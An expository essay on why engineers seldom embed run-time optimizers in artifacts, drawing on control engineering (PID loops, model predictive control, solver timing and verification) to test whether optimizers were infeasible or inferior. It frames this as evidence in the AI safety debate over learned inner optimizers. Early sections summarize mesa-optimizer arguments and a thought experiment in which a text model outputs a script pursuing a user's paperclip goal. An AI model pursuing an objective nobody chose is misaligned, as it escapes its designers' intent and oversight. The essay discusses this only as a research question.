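# Why engineers avoid embedded optimizers: testing inability against inferiority

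## Embedded optimizers and the dispute over the engineering record

An embedded optimizer is a part of a finished artifact that, while running, compares candidate actions or plans against an objective and outputs the best it finds. A chess program contains one, which scores many possible moves and plays the one with the highest score. Bridges, toasters, and most of the controllers that hold temperatures and pressures steady in factories do not. Engineers worked out beforehand how these artifacts should respond, and the artifacts respond that way without comparing alternatives.

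The reason engineers avoid embedded optimizers matters to AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some researchers in the field expect that training a system hard enough on difficult problems will produce an optimizer inside it, possibly one with an objective nobody chose. Sceptics point out that engineers solve difficult problems all the time and seldom use embedded optimizers to do it. The strength of this evidence depends on why engineers leave them out. They may have been unable to make optimizers reliable enough to use, or designs without optimizers may be better even when reliable optimizers are available.

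### Three ways to heat a room

A thermostat meant to keep a room at 20 °C might switch the heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. If the room is at 17 °C, the heater goes on. The thermostat contains a target and acts to reach it, but it never compares possible actions.

A PID controller is a fixed feedback rule that sets an input from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative). In symbols, with *e* for the error:

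heater power = K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (sum of past and present *e*) + K₃ × (change in *e*)

The engineer picks the three constants. If the error is 3 degrees now and was 4 at the only earlier reading, the sum is 7 and the change is −1. With constants of 1, 0.1 and 0.2, the rule gives 3 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 3.5 kilowatts. This rule is more sophisticated than a thermostat, but it is still not search, because it calculates one number without considering alternatives.

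Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly solves an optimization problem over a predicted future and applies only the first step of the solution. According to Żak (2009), the controller uses current measurements, the current state of the system it controls, and a model of that system's behavior at each sampling instant. From these it calculates the sequence of future inputs that scores best on a performance index while respecting the limits on the inputs. The algorithm that carries out this search is called the solver.

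Suppose the heater can run at 0, 2 or 4 kilowatts. In the model, the room loses 1 degree every quarter-hour and gains 1 degree for each kilowatt. The controller considers the next two quarter-hours, so there are nine possible plans. Each plan's penalty is the squared distance from 20 °C at the end of each quarter-hour, plus half a point per kilowatt for energy. The table gives the best plan for each first setting.

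| First setting | Second setting | Predicted temperatures | Distance cost | Energy cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 4 kW | 16 °C, then 19 °C | 17 | 2 | 19 |
| 2 kW | 2 kW | 18 °C, then 19 °C | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 kW | 0 kW | 20 °C, then 19 °C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The third plan has the lowest score, so the heater runs at 4 kilowatts. That plan then switches the heater off for the second quarter-hour, but the controller doesn't carry out this step automatically. It first measures the room temperature again. Suppose someone has left a door open and the room is at 19 °C instead of the predicted 20 °C. The solver compares nine new plans starting from 19 °C. The best plan that starts at 0 kilowatts now scores 6, the best that starts at 4 scores 7, and the best that starts at 2 scores only 2. So the heater runs at 2 kilowatts instead of switching off as the old plan specified.

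This recalculation makes MPC a form of feedback. *MPC Part I* (Jones, Borrelli and Morari, 2015) illustrates it with a racing driver who computes the fastest path around the track, carries out the first action, and must then plan again because another car may be around the corner. Industrial problems have far too many possible plans to list, so solvers use mathematical shortcuts to avoid checking most of them, but the principle is the same as with the nine plans.

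Some people would not draw the line between the PID controller and MPC. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), distinguishes selection, in which a process tries many options and keeps the best, from control, in which a system gets one path through the world and must steer it well. His standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile. He would call both "optimization". The narrower usage fits the present question better, because the dispute is about why so few of the millions of controllers that engineers build use search.

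### Search before shipping and search in use

The second distinction, between design-time and run-time optimization, causes more confusion than the first. Design-time optimization is search that someone does before deployment and whose result ships as a fixed rule, table, program or network. Run-time optimization is search that the artifact itself does in use, for the case at hand. An engineer may have a computer compare thousands of wing shapes for weeks, but the resulting wing contains no optimizer.

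*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself runs no algorithm. The paper counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Whether a system does this depends on its internal structure, which its behaviour may not reveal.

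A system's behaviour may not reveal whether it contains an optimizer. An engineer could run the heater's nine-plan calculation in the office for every possible temperature and ship only a table of the results: at 17 °C use 4 kilowatts, at 19 °C use 2, at 21 °C use none. A heater with this table would behave exactly like the one with the solver, but it would not contain an optimizer.

Machine learning is design-time optimization on an enormous scale. A training algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters until the network scores well, and engineers then deploy it. Hubinger and colleagues argue that most image classifiers produced this way are like the bottle cap, in that they result from optimization but do not run a search themselves. But a trained network could also run its own search, and they call such a network a mesa-optimizer. The term recurs throughout the AI safety side of this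 debate.

When should one expect the search to move from the designer into the artifact? Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, offer a toy model. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. The designer has P bits to spend and the artifact will meet N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building in an optimizer that supplies x bits at run time costs the designer f(x) bits. Whatever is left gets spread over all the situations, while the run-time search goes entirely into the one at hand. Each situation therefore receives

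(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits and a 10-bit optimizer uses 200 of them. With 10 kinds of situation (N = 10), a design without the optimizer gets 100 bits per situation and a design with it gets 80 + 10 = 90, so adding the optimizer makes the design worse. With 1,000 kinds, the design without it gets 1 bit per situation and the design with it gets 0.8 + 10 = 10.8. As N grows, the contribution from P shrinks towards zero, leaving only the run-time search.

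The post's model assumes that situations have nothing useful in common. One commenter objected that GPT-2, an early language model, handled many different tasks with a single policy. The post's model also leaves out wrong answers from an optimizer and the effort of checking one, which are what worry working engineers. It gives a reason to expect optimizers in varied environments only if they work as intended, which isn't enough to expect them in practice.

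### The dispute

Some writers on AI safety hold that the best solutions to open-ended problems, where nobody can list in advance the situations that will arise, tend to contain optimizers. Critics answer that engineers have solved many hard problems and rarely built optimizers into the solutions. They argue that people with money at stake would have used optimizers if they were so good. Defenders reply that engineers could not use them because they lacked the computing power, the models or the means of checking the result, so the record shows what was feasible but is little evidence of what is best. Critics can respond that engineers would have preferred the simpler design even if they could have built optimizers.

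The opening claim is better documented than the replies. Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, which probably dates from 2016 according to the LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same title, starts with evolution, where natural selection optimized DNA so hard that in one case the DNA came to specify brains, which then did optimizing of their own. Demski puts the claim in terms closer to engineering. He writes that the best known way to implement very powerful controllers is to use search inside them, and he gives chess programs as an example.

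*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* extends the claim to a system that does no planning itself. In its thought experiment, a user asks a text-prediction model for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model outputs a short script that would query the model for ideas, query it again for code to carry out each one, and run that code. Nobody gave the model a goal about paperclips; it output the script because a program that pursues the user's goal was a good answer to the question. The thought experiment does not test the claim, but it explains why some people expect optimizers to appear even where designers tried to leave them out.

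The claim is only about the best solutions. In the discussion beneath the post by Hubinger and colleagues, a commenter expected that a large enough bundle of learned rules of thumb could play chess well with no search at all, but thought the strongest player at any given level of computing power would probably still have a small search on top. Both could easily be true. An engineer who needs only a good enough player could then leave out the search without showing that the claim is false.

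The nearest thing to a theory of the critics' side is *Search versus design*, an essay on how people engineer things they can trust. It argues that human designers build an artifact up in pieces and keep rearranging the pieces so that each has a simple and accurate description, whereas training a neural network involves no such step and the result is hard to trust. This contrast concerns how artifacts are made, so it does not settle whether they contain optimizers. A modular design, meaning one split into parts with separate, understandable functions, may have an optimizer as one of its parts. One of the essay's own examples of a tidy module is a solver, a piece of code that takes an objective and a starting point and returns a minimum.

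### How rare are they?

The critics' premise is roughly right for the lowest level of industrial control. In a 2011 review of the process industries, which transform materials physically or chemically (as in oil refining, papermaking and cement), Craig, Aldrich and colleagues reported that structures built from single PID loops still dominated most applications. But they also described MPC as a standard in various industries since the 1980s. The two usually work together. PID loops hold each temperature or flow at its target value, or setpoint, and an MPC layer above them computes those setpoints. In petrochemical plants, a further optimizer using a large steady-state model of the plant often sits alongside the MPC layer.

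How common optimizers look depends on whether one counts control loops or refineries. Optimizers are scarce among control loops, but it is ordinary for a refinery to have one somewhere in its control system. A critic who cites the first count and a defender who cites the second can therefore be describing the same plant.

Software is harder to characterize. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, doubts that trained networks will contain search but holds that human programmers lean towards it. It argues that programmers want short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and that the shortest program that solves a problem exactly is usually some form of explicit search. If this were generally true, the critics' premise would be wrong for a large branch of engineering. But the post calls this a simplistic model of programming and gives no count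 of real programs. *Search versus design* offers weak evidence the other way, since it describes only one small script. Its author spent about five hours writing a tool to set up cloud-computing projects and made notes every ten minutes. As described, the finished tool read a configuration file, made a series of calls to a remote service and waited for replies, none of which amounts to search.

Embedded optimizers are therefore uncommon but far from absent, so "engineers don't use them" is too inaccurate to serve as a premise. It is more useful to ask why they appear where they do. Any good explanation of why a PID loop has no optimizer must also be consistent with the MPC layer directly above it having one.

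### Two hypotheses, each in two strengths

The inability hypothesis is that engineers left optimizers out because they lacked the computing power, models or verification methods to make them reliable. Verification means showing before use, by proof, analysis or testing, that an artifact meets its requirements. In the strong form of the hypothesis, inability explains every absence, so optimizers will spread to every open-ended task once those obstacles are removed, after some adoption lag. Adoption lag is the time between a reliable optimizer becoming available for a task and its routine use there. In the weak form, inability explains most of the absences and other causes explain the rest.

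The inferiority hypothesis is that engineers left optimizers out because designs without them are better overall, and would still be better if reliable optimizers were available. This overall comparison includes price, speed, upkeep and how easy the design is to understand when it breaks. In the strong form of the hypothesis, this is the whole explanation, so removing the obstacles to reliable optimizers would not change what engineers build. In the weak form, it is most of the explanation.

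Both hypotheses concern only open-ended tasks. Tic-tac-toe is not one of them, because simple rules play it perfectly, and no defender of optimizers thinks a better solver would change that. But this restriction could make the argument circular, since a defender could label as open-ended exactly those tasks where optimizers later succeeded. To avoid this, tasks must be classified before the results are known, based on how many situations an artifact will encounter and how new they will be.

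The two weak forms cannot both be true, because inability and inferiority cannot each account for more than half of engineers' avoidance of embedded optimizers. Both could be false, for example if habit, regulation and slow adoption together explain more than either, or if inability is the main cause in some industries and inferiority in others.

The two hypotheses are easy to confuse because an unreliable optimizer is also an inferior one. Craig and colleagues attribute the success of PID controllers partly to the fact that engineers can generally install them without a model of the process. Under the inability hypothesis, this matters because engineers could not get a good enough model, while under the inferiority hypothesis, it matters because a model costs money to build and maintain and the fixed rule does well enough without one. Either hypothesis could explain why a plant manager chose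 PID in 1985. They make different predictions about what that manager would do if given an accurate model and a solver that never fails.

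## The case that engineers could not build reliable optimizers

In 1985 nobody could have sold that plant manager a solver that never fails. The strongest form of the inability hypothesis is that engineers who wanted an optimizer inside a working artifact faced four obstacles. The solver might not answer in time, the processor might be too weak to run it, the model might be wrong, and nobody could show in advance that the answers would be acceptable.

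Engineers who build embedded solvers largely support this case in their accounts of the field's history. *Towards Dependable Embedded Model Predictive Control* (Johansen, 2014) notes that the process industries prefer MPC for advanced control but that cars, aircraft, medical devices and robots make little use of it. It attributes this limited use to the difficulty of running numerical optimization on small computers and of verifying it. Dueri, Zhang and Açikmeşe (2014), whose solver guided a NASA test rocket, write in *Automated Custom Code Generation for Embedded, Real-time Second Order Cone Programming* that engineers historically kept optimization for design work on the ground because they did not believe it was reliable enough to run on its own in real time.

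### Time

A controller has to act at fixed intervals. *Embedded Optimization Methods for Industrial Automatic Control* (Ferreau, Almér and colleagues, 2017) gives typical intervals for MPC of a few seconds or minutes in a process plant, 10 to 100 milliseconds in a car, and 20 to 1,000 microseconds in power electronics. A PID controller does the same few calculations each time, so an engineer can time it once, whereas a solver's workload depends on the problem it gets.

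Active-set solvers, a common type in MPC, take a number of steps that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the plan. At the best plan some inputs sit at their limits, and the solver has to find out which. It starts with a guess, solves the resulting equations, adds or drops one limit and repeats. If a plan has 10 inputs and each can be at its minimum, at its maximum or in between, there are 59,049 combinations. With 20 inputs there are about 3.5 billion, though the solver usually needs to try very few of them.

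In *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, Arnström, Broman and Axehill (2023) calculated the exact worst-case running time for a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart by planning ten steps ahead. They sorted all the problems the controller could meet into 89,149 groups, with the solver taking the same steps for every problem in a group, and timed one problem from each group on the microcontroller. The slowest took 136,809 processor cycles. A leading commercial timing analyser, which works from the program code, could guarantee only that the solver would finish within 5.7 million cycles. An engineer who relied on that bound would have needed a processor about 40 times faster than the task required. Timing a random sample of problems gives lower figures, but the sample may miss the slowest one. Arnström and colleagues describe their method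 as the first to find the exact worst-case time for linear model predictive control.

An engineer can also stop the solver after a fixed number of iterations and use whatever answer it has reached. Johansen says embedded MPC usually has to work this way. *EIQP* (Wu, Xiao and Braatz, 2025) calls this "cheating" because the limit guarantees an answer on time but not a good one. Bad answers also tend to come when they do the most harm, because the solver needs more iterations than usual after a sudden disturbance. In the paper's example, a car or drone in a sharp turn may leave its path if the solver stops too early.

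### Hardware

Even the average case was too slow for many products. According to Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry engagement with control research*, embedded processors are often several generations behind desktop ones because they have to meet real-time requirements and survive harsh environments, and because certifying a new one for safety-critical use takes a long time. Price is another reason, and as late as 2012 several makers of digital thermostats still put 8-bit microprocessors in some products. Spacecraft are an extreme case because of radiation. Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues (2021), in *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation*, point out that the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with a flight computer based on 20-year-old technology.

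Cheap processors also do less precise arithmetic. *Lift, Partition, and Project* (2022) warns that rounding errors can make an active-set solver cycle through the same guesses forever, even when it would provably finish in exact arithmetic. An engineer could therefore ship a solver that never returns an answer, despite having a proof that it meets its deadline.

People mostly used optimization at run time where they had time to spare. Boyd's 2009 talk, *Real-time Embedded Convex Optimization*, described existing systems that made new decisions every few minutes or less often. *Real-Time Convex Optimization in Signal Processing* (Mattingley and Boyd, 2010) attributed this to the methods' reputation for requiring a lot of computation. As late as 2013, Jerez, Goulart and colleagues put their solver on a reconfigurable chip because software solvers were too slow and costly for small devices and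 used too much power (*Embedded Predictive Control on an FPGA using the Fast Gradient Method*).

This partly explains why a refinery has MPC directly above its PID loops, where it has seconds or minutes to compute an answer. Johansen adds that the PID loops, sometimes with a separate safety system, already keep the plant stable, so engineers could run MPC on ordinary office computers that were powerful and cheap but not very dependable. If the MPC layer crashes, the PID loops go on holding their last setpoints, but the PID loops have no comparable layer beneath them.

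### Models

An optimizer ranks plans by the scores its model predicts, so it tends to pick plans whose scores are too high. Suppose it compares equally good plans, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The top-scoring of 10 plans will be overrated by 1.5 points on average, and the top-scoring of 1,000 by 3.2 points. Searching more plans increases the overestimate, and nothing in the output reveals it. Real plans differ in quality, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

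The problem is worse near limits, where the most profitable plans often lie. Imagine a reactor that yields more the hotter it runs, with a catalyst that fails if its hottest point goes above 200 °C. No sensor reaches that point, so the model has to estimate its temperature. An optimizer will push the estimate up to 200 °C. If that estimate is 5 degrees too low, the hottest point is really at 205 °C and the catalyst fails. Engineers can tell the optimizer to keep the estimate below 190 °C, but to choose that margin they need to know how wrong the model can be.

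Feedback limits the damage from a poor model, since an error that the sensors reveal early does little harm. Poor models are a serious obstacle mainly when nobody can measure the important quantity, or when the harm is done before the next measurement.

I would expect this obstacle to explain the least of the four, if the comparison between aircraft and refineries is any guide.

Samad and colleagues note that flight-control engineers can start from the equations of motion, but most process engineers have to fit their models to plant data. Yet in 2020 refineries, petrochemical plants and paper machines ran MPC, while commercial aircraft still flew on PID loops whose constants change with flight conditions. If poor models had been the main obstacle, airliners should have had optimizers before refineries did.

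### Assurance

Samad and colleagues attribute the airliners' PID loops at least partly to certification. They also note that mistakes are expensive to correct in mass-produced devices. A chemical reactor has a custom controller and often an engineer on site who can adjust it. A car or an implanted medical device may have hundreds of thousands of identical copies, and changing the controller means a recall. Johansen adds that some systems have no safe state to fall back on. Operators can shut down a plant, but not an aircraft in flight.

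Ferreau and colleagues write that industry needs a solver in such a product to deliver a sufficiently accurate answer within the time limit, with no human to overrule it. If engineers can't rule out a failure, the system must at least detect it and switch to a backup.

An embedded optimizer can fail to output anything, whereas a PID controller always outputs a number. Suppose the heater with settings of 0, 2 and 4 kilowatts must bring the room to at least 18 °C by the end of the next quarter-hour. If the room is at 14 °C, full power adds 4 degrees and the room loses 1, so it reaches only 17 °C. All nine plans break the requirement, so a solver that accepts only plans within the limits has nothing to output. Wu and colleagues mention unknown disturbances and modelling errors as causes of this in practice.

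Engineers have two main remedies. They can let the solver break a limit but add a penalty, for example 100 points for each degree below 18 °C. The heater then runs at full power, which is sensible, but the limit is no longer guaranteed, and Wu and colleagues say that this makes the controlled system's stability hard to guarantee. Or engineers can have the solver report that no plan exists and hand over to a backup controller, but the report must then be correct and on time. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of detection on batches of 100 random problems with contradictory limits. Their own solver detected every contradiction, while two widely used solvers missed some, one of them even when allowed up to 500,000 iterations.

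A solver that works perfectly can still drive a plant into an unsafe state, so engineers also need to check the solver and plant together. Holaza, Takács and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Verification of Implicitly Defined MPC Feedback Laws*, show how to do this for a linear plant. But their check requires solving an optimization problem with both continuous and integer variables, which is generally harder than the problems the controller solves.

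### What convexity changes

The obstacles of time and assurance depend heavily on whether the problem is convex. A set of plans is convex if any blend of two allowed plans is also allowed. A penalty is convex, or bowl-shaped, if the penalty for a blend of two plans is never higher than the same blend of their penalties. Steering around a tree is not a convex problem, because passing on either side is allowed but the path halfway between hits the tree. The problem of the heater with three settings isn't convex either, because the heater can't run at 1 kilowatt. It would be convex if the heater could run at any power from 0 to 4 kilowatts.

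In a convex problem, a plan that beats all its near neighbours is the best plan overall, so the solver never has to search elsewhere for a better one. Malyuta and colleagues note that suitable algorithms find the best plan if any plan meets the constraints, and otherwise prove that none does. They add that an engineer can calculate beforehand the most arithmetic the algorithms will need for a given accuracy, and that this maximum grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem.

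The solver by Wu and colleagues has an exact formula for the number of iterations:

N = log((n + 1) / ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213 / √(n + 1)), rounded up

Here n is the number of constraints, as they count them, and ε is the permitted error. With 99 constraints and an error of one in a million, the solver takes 436 iterations, whatever the numbers in the problem. With 399 constraints it takes 947. This guarantee requires many extra iterations, since by their account the methods behind most commercial solvers of this family probably need fewer than 50. But those methods occasionally diverge and never reach an answer.

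Convexity does not make up for a bad model or the wrong algorithm. The pendulum problem is convex, but active-set solvers still take exponential time on such problems in the worst case.

Malyuta and colleagues say that for nonconvex problems there is no general guarantee that a solver will find a plan or show that none exists. A vehicle that must pass 20 trees, each on the left or the right, has over a million possible routes, and a solver that improves one route step by step may never find a better one. In special cases, engineers can rewrite such a problem exactly as a convex one. More often they solve a series of convex approximations, which comes with weaker guarantees. *A risk analysis framework for real-time control systems* (Bisgaard, Hewing and Domahidi, 2021) studies the reliability of nonlinear MPC by simulating random scenarios, which yields an estimate of the risk rather than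 a proof.

Malyuta and colleagues describe vehicle trajectory planning as "almost always nonconvex". Open-ended tasks are probably even harder to optimize, since they involve more either-or choices. The inability hypothesis is therefore strongest for the tasks that matter most to the AI safety dispute, and weakest for the small convex problems on which engineers have made the most progress.

### The advantage of search in new cases

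The four obstacles explain why engineers might have gone without optimizers, but not why they should have wanted them. For that, defenders rely on a point made by Hubinger and colleagues, that a system with its own search can work out an action for a new situation immediately, whereas someone has to change a fixed policy first. Hubinger and colleagues formalize this idea in a model of optimization effort spread over many cases.

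In the heater example, both the solver and the table of precomputed answers give 4 kilowatts at 17 °C. Suppose the price of electricity then rises so that each kilowatt adds 8 penalty points instead of half a point. The best plan that starts at 4 kilowatts now totals 33 penalty points, and the best that starts at 2 totals 29. Once someone enters the new price, the solver switches to 2 kilowatts, but the table still gives 4.

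An engineer could add prices to the table, but each added quantity multiplies the table's size. In the pendulum example, eight quantities define each problem, so a crude table with ten values for each would have 100 million entries. The microcontroller had only 512 kilobytes of permanent memory. Cleverer ways to store the answers exist, but Arnström and colleagues say that these also soon outgrow embedded hardware as problems get larger.

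This argument has a limit, because the advantage of search is greatest when the situation is new but the model still describes it well. A solver can handle a new price because its model already includes prices. If the model leaves out what is new, the solver will go on optimizing the wrong problem. A PID controller can cope with some surprises that nobody prepared it for. If someone leaves a door open, the error grows and the controller raises the heater's power, even though it has no model of doors.

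### When absence starts to count

The inability hypothesis can explain almost any case in which engineers leave an optimizer out of a product. A defender can say that the solver was too slow or, if it was fast enough, that perhaps the processor was too weak, the model too poor, or the proof incomplete. To make the hypothesis falsifiable, defenders have to name a date or a capability after which the continued absence of optimizers would count against it.

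The engineering literature offers several candidates, and they are far apart.

| Year | Capability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Embedded convex optimization in use for decisions every few minutes or longer | Boyd |
| 2010 | Convex problems solved in microseconds or milliseconds under strict deadlines | Mattingley and Boyd |
| 2023 | Exact worst-case solving time for linear MPC on a given microcontroller | Arnström and colleagues |
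| 2025 | Convex solver with a fixed iteration count that also detects when no plan exists | Wu and colleagues |

Someone who defends the inability explanation must decide whether engineers needed only speed or a complete guarantee. If speed was enough, the explanation began to fail for small convex problems around 2010. Requiring a guarantee extends it to 2025, and perhaps longer, since Wu and colleagues ran their tests on a desktop computer. Either standard is defensible if the defender chooses it before looking at what engineers did next. The defender should also decide in advance how much time to allow for adoption. Ten years is generous for a thermostat but may be short for an airliner, because aircraft stay in service for decades.

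The standard also shouldn't demand more than the task requires. Johansen proposes a monitor that simulates the MPC controller's next actions and switches to a dependable backup if the prediction looks bad. Where such a backup is practical, the optimizer doesn't have to be infallible, so a defender can no longer cite the lack of a perfect solver. For nonconvex tasks no date is available yet, but a defender could specify the solver needed, one that runs on a processor cheap enough for the product and always, before the deadline, either returns an acceptable plan or reports failure.

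There is also reason to discount some of the testimony that engineers could not build reliable optimizers. Johansen, Dueri, Ferreau, Wu and their colleagues all work on embedded optimization, so they know the obstacles well, but they also have an interest in describing them as technical problems that better solvers would fix. An engineer who was content with a PID loop and never wanted an optimizer had little reason to write a paper about it.

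## The case that optimizers are the worse design

Sigurd Skogestad, a professor of chemical engineering in Trondheim, defends the industrial practice of building control systems from PID loops and a few simple connecting parts in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023). He wrote it because many engineers and researchers think these designs are outdated and expect model predictive control (MPC) to replace them. His central claim is that even an engineer with a detailed model may do better without MPC, which is the inferiority hypothesis applied to process control.

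### Control from simple parts

Ratio control shows how little information such a design needs. Suppose a plant dilutes syrup with water and must keep the viscosity constant. Viscosity depends on the two flows in a complicated way, but it stays the same as long as their ratio does. An engineer can therefore measure the syrup flow, multiply it by a constant and use the result as the setpoint for the water, without the model of viscosity that an optimizer would need. If 10 litres of syrup a minute need 4 of water, 15 litres need 6.

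In cascade control, one loop supplies another loop's setpoint. A controller could hold the level in a tank by moving the outlet valve directly, but the flow through a valve is hard to predict from its position, so it is easier to add a flow meter. A fast inner loop then moves the valve until the measured flow matches its setpoint, and a slower outer loop adjusts that setpoint to correct the level. The engineer tunes the inner loop on the running plant, then the outer one, without having to model the valve.

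According to Skogestad, each tuning parameter in these designs usually has a direct and clear effect on the plant's response. He also argues that simple systems are less sensitive to model errors, because they rely more on feedback from the real process, and that they are easier to correct after something unforeseen happens. If the flow in the tank example follows its setpoint but the level keeps swinging, the engineer knows to check the outer loop first.

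Simple parts can even find the cheapest operating point. Suppose a pump runs most cheaply at 10 litres a second, and its cost rises as the square of the distance from 10, but its pipe can take only 8. One controller raises an artificial price on flow while the flow is above the pipe's limit and lowers it while the flow is below. Another adjusts the flow until the slope of the cost, 2 × (flow − 10), and the price add up to zero. They settle at a flow of 8 and a price of 4. If engineers then fit a pipe that can take 12, the flow rises to 10 and the price falls to zero, where it is held by a selector that passes on the larger of the price and zero.

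Skogestad shows that this arrangement of controllers makes the optimal switch between running at a limit and running freely, once the plant has settled. The controllers push the real plant towards the optimum without comparing candidate plans, so engineers can sometimes get an optimal result with no embedded optimizer.

### Where MPC falls short and where it is better

Skogestad lists seven shortcomings of MPC in the order he expects users to care about them. The right-hand column of the table, which is not his, marks which shortcomings would disappear if the solver were fast and engineers could fully verify the controller.

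| Shortcoming | Removed by a fast, verified solver? |
|---|---|
| Needs a dynamic model of every variable it uses, which is costly to build and maintain | No |
| Provides integral, ratio and cascade control only indirectly and with much effort | No |
| Needs a model that usually doesn't exist when a new plant starts up, so a simpler system gets there first | No |
| Is hard to tune, especially where some responses should be fast and others slow | Mostly not |
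| Takes long, complex calculations for large problems | Yes |
| Handles model errors in an ad hoc way | Partly |
| Estimates the plant's condition separately from choosing the action, which is not optimal in general | Partly |

MPC does not by itself include integral control, the part of a PID controller that uses the accumulated error. Engineers usually get it by adding to the model a fictitious disturbance that builds up over time. The larger they make this disturbance, the more the controller relies on feedback. Skogestad complains that engineers who want feedback cannot specify it directly.

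He also lists cases in which MPC is usually better and simpler. It suits processes that are strongly nonlinear, those whose variables strongly affect one another, and those where several inputs must work together to control one output. It is good at acting on a measured disturbance before the output changes. It can also use advance information, so a heating controller given tonight's electricity prices could warm the room before they rise.

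The main disagreement is over how to handle limits on temperatures, pressures and flows. *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) attributes MPC's wide use in the process industries to its ability to handle these limits, and notes that a plant with less variation can run closer to them. Skogestad answers that selectors and similar parts handle limits well in most cases, and cites a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman challenge, on which PID loops did better. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) makes the same argument with two more case studies.

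None of this supports the strong form of the inferiority hypothesis. Skogestad would start with simple parts and turn to MPC when they become too complicated or can't do the job, and the cases he concedes to MPC are mostly the harder ones. He does expect simple designs to keep dominating in cars and aircraft because they are effective, whereas Samad and colleagues attribute at least part of the airliners' conservatism to certification. Skogestad also has a stake, since he urges academics in his paper to work on the methods he favours.

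### Estimating and acting separately

Skogestad calls the last item on his list a fundamental problem with MPC. A controller rarely measures every quantity in its model. For example, the temperature inside the walls affects how fast a room cools, but most rooms have no sensor there. The usual solution is to estimate the missing quantities and then choose an action as if the estimates were exact.

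This shortcut needs justifying. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that an estimate with the smallest error doesn't automatically lead to the lowest control cost. By a theorem called the separation principle, the shortcut loses nothing if the model is linear and correct, the penalty is quadratic, and the disturbances and measurement errors follow bell curves. Control engineers call this case LQG, for linear-quadratic-Gaussian.

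The theorem assumes that the controller's actions don't affect how uncertain its estimates are. A wrong model violates this assumption. Suppose the heater is 10% stronger than modeled. When the heater is off, this error doesn't affect the predicted temperature. At 4 kilowatts, the room gains 4.4 degrees instead of 4, so the prediction is 0.4 degrees too low. The action has changed the error in the estimate, which will affect the next action, and errors in the two can make each other worse.

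*Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that a controller of this kind has no guaranteed tolerance for error in the strength of its actuator (the device, such as a heater, that carries out its decisions) when it has to estimate what it can't measure. Engineers already knew that the controller would tolerate an error of a factor of two if it could measure everything in its model.

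His counterexample is an unstable system with two internal quantities, of which the controller measures one. Let *m* be the actuator's real strength divided by its strength in the model. The system is unstable whenever

m > 1 + 1 / (d × f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here *q* is the weight the design puts on errors relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the disturbances it assumes. If both are 60, *d* and *f* are each 10, and an actuator slightly more than 1% too strong makes the system unstable. If both are 9,600, an excess of slightly more than 0.01% is enough. The limit is never above 6.25%, whatever the values of *q* and σ. Doyle remarked that engineers had often raised these settings believing it made a controller more tolerant, though in this example it shrinks the margin.

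This result is about LQG controllers, which strictly speaking are not embedded optimizers, because they multiply their estimates by constants calculated beforehand and do no search while running. Skogestad can extend the result to MPC because MPC reduces to the same kind of formula when the model is linear, the penalty is quadratic and no limits are active. But then the fault comes from optimizing against a model as if it were exact, and replacing the solver with a table of precomputed answers would not fix it.

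The trouble has other sources besides estimation. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) shows that a controller that acts at fixed intervals, as digital ones do, has no guaranteed margin even if it measures every quantity in its model. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) concludes that control based on the separation principle is not generally reliable in systems where the control inputs change what the sensors can reveal, even with a correct model.

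In practice these failures seem to be uncommon. Skogestad concedes that LQG and MPC usually tolerate model errors well, at least when engineers tune them properly. One technique is to adjust the assumed noise levels until the controller becomes more tolerant, even if they no longer match the real noise. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. His counterexample shows that adequate margins aren't guaranteed, which is a good reason to check an optimizer but a weaker reason to leave it out.

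### Robust yet fragile

Doyle later made a broader argument about optimization with Carlson in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, which models a forest on a 32-by-32 grid where each square is empty or holds a tree. A spark lands somewhere, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one. The designer knows where sparks are likely and wants as many trees as possible to survive on average. Optimization produces a dense forest with firebreaks close together where sparks are common and far apart elsewhere. On average, more than 90% of the squares still hold trees after a spark.

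This forest is fragile in two ways. If a tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread across it. If sparks start to land in new places, they hit the large unprotected blocks. In a row of 12 trees with room for one firebreak, where 90% of sparks hit the first three trees, the best place for the firebreak is after the third tree, which gives an average loss of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 trees. A firebreak in the middle gives a loss of 6. But if sparks become equally likely everywhere, the optimized row loses 7.5 trees on average, while the row with the middle firebreak still loses 6.

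Doyle calls this "robust yet fragile". Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly protect themselves by accepting less than the peak yield. They also stress that the forest is not a realistic model of any particular system.

The forest is optimized only at design time, since nobody moves the firebreaks once the trees have grown. Skogestad applies the idea to MPC, which he thinks tends to be highly optimized for one definition of the problem. But if its model covered the change, a run-time optimizer could move the firebreaks once it detected that the sparks were landing elsewhere, just as the heater's solver could adapt to a new electricity price.

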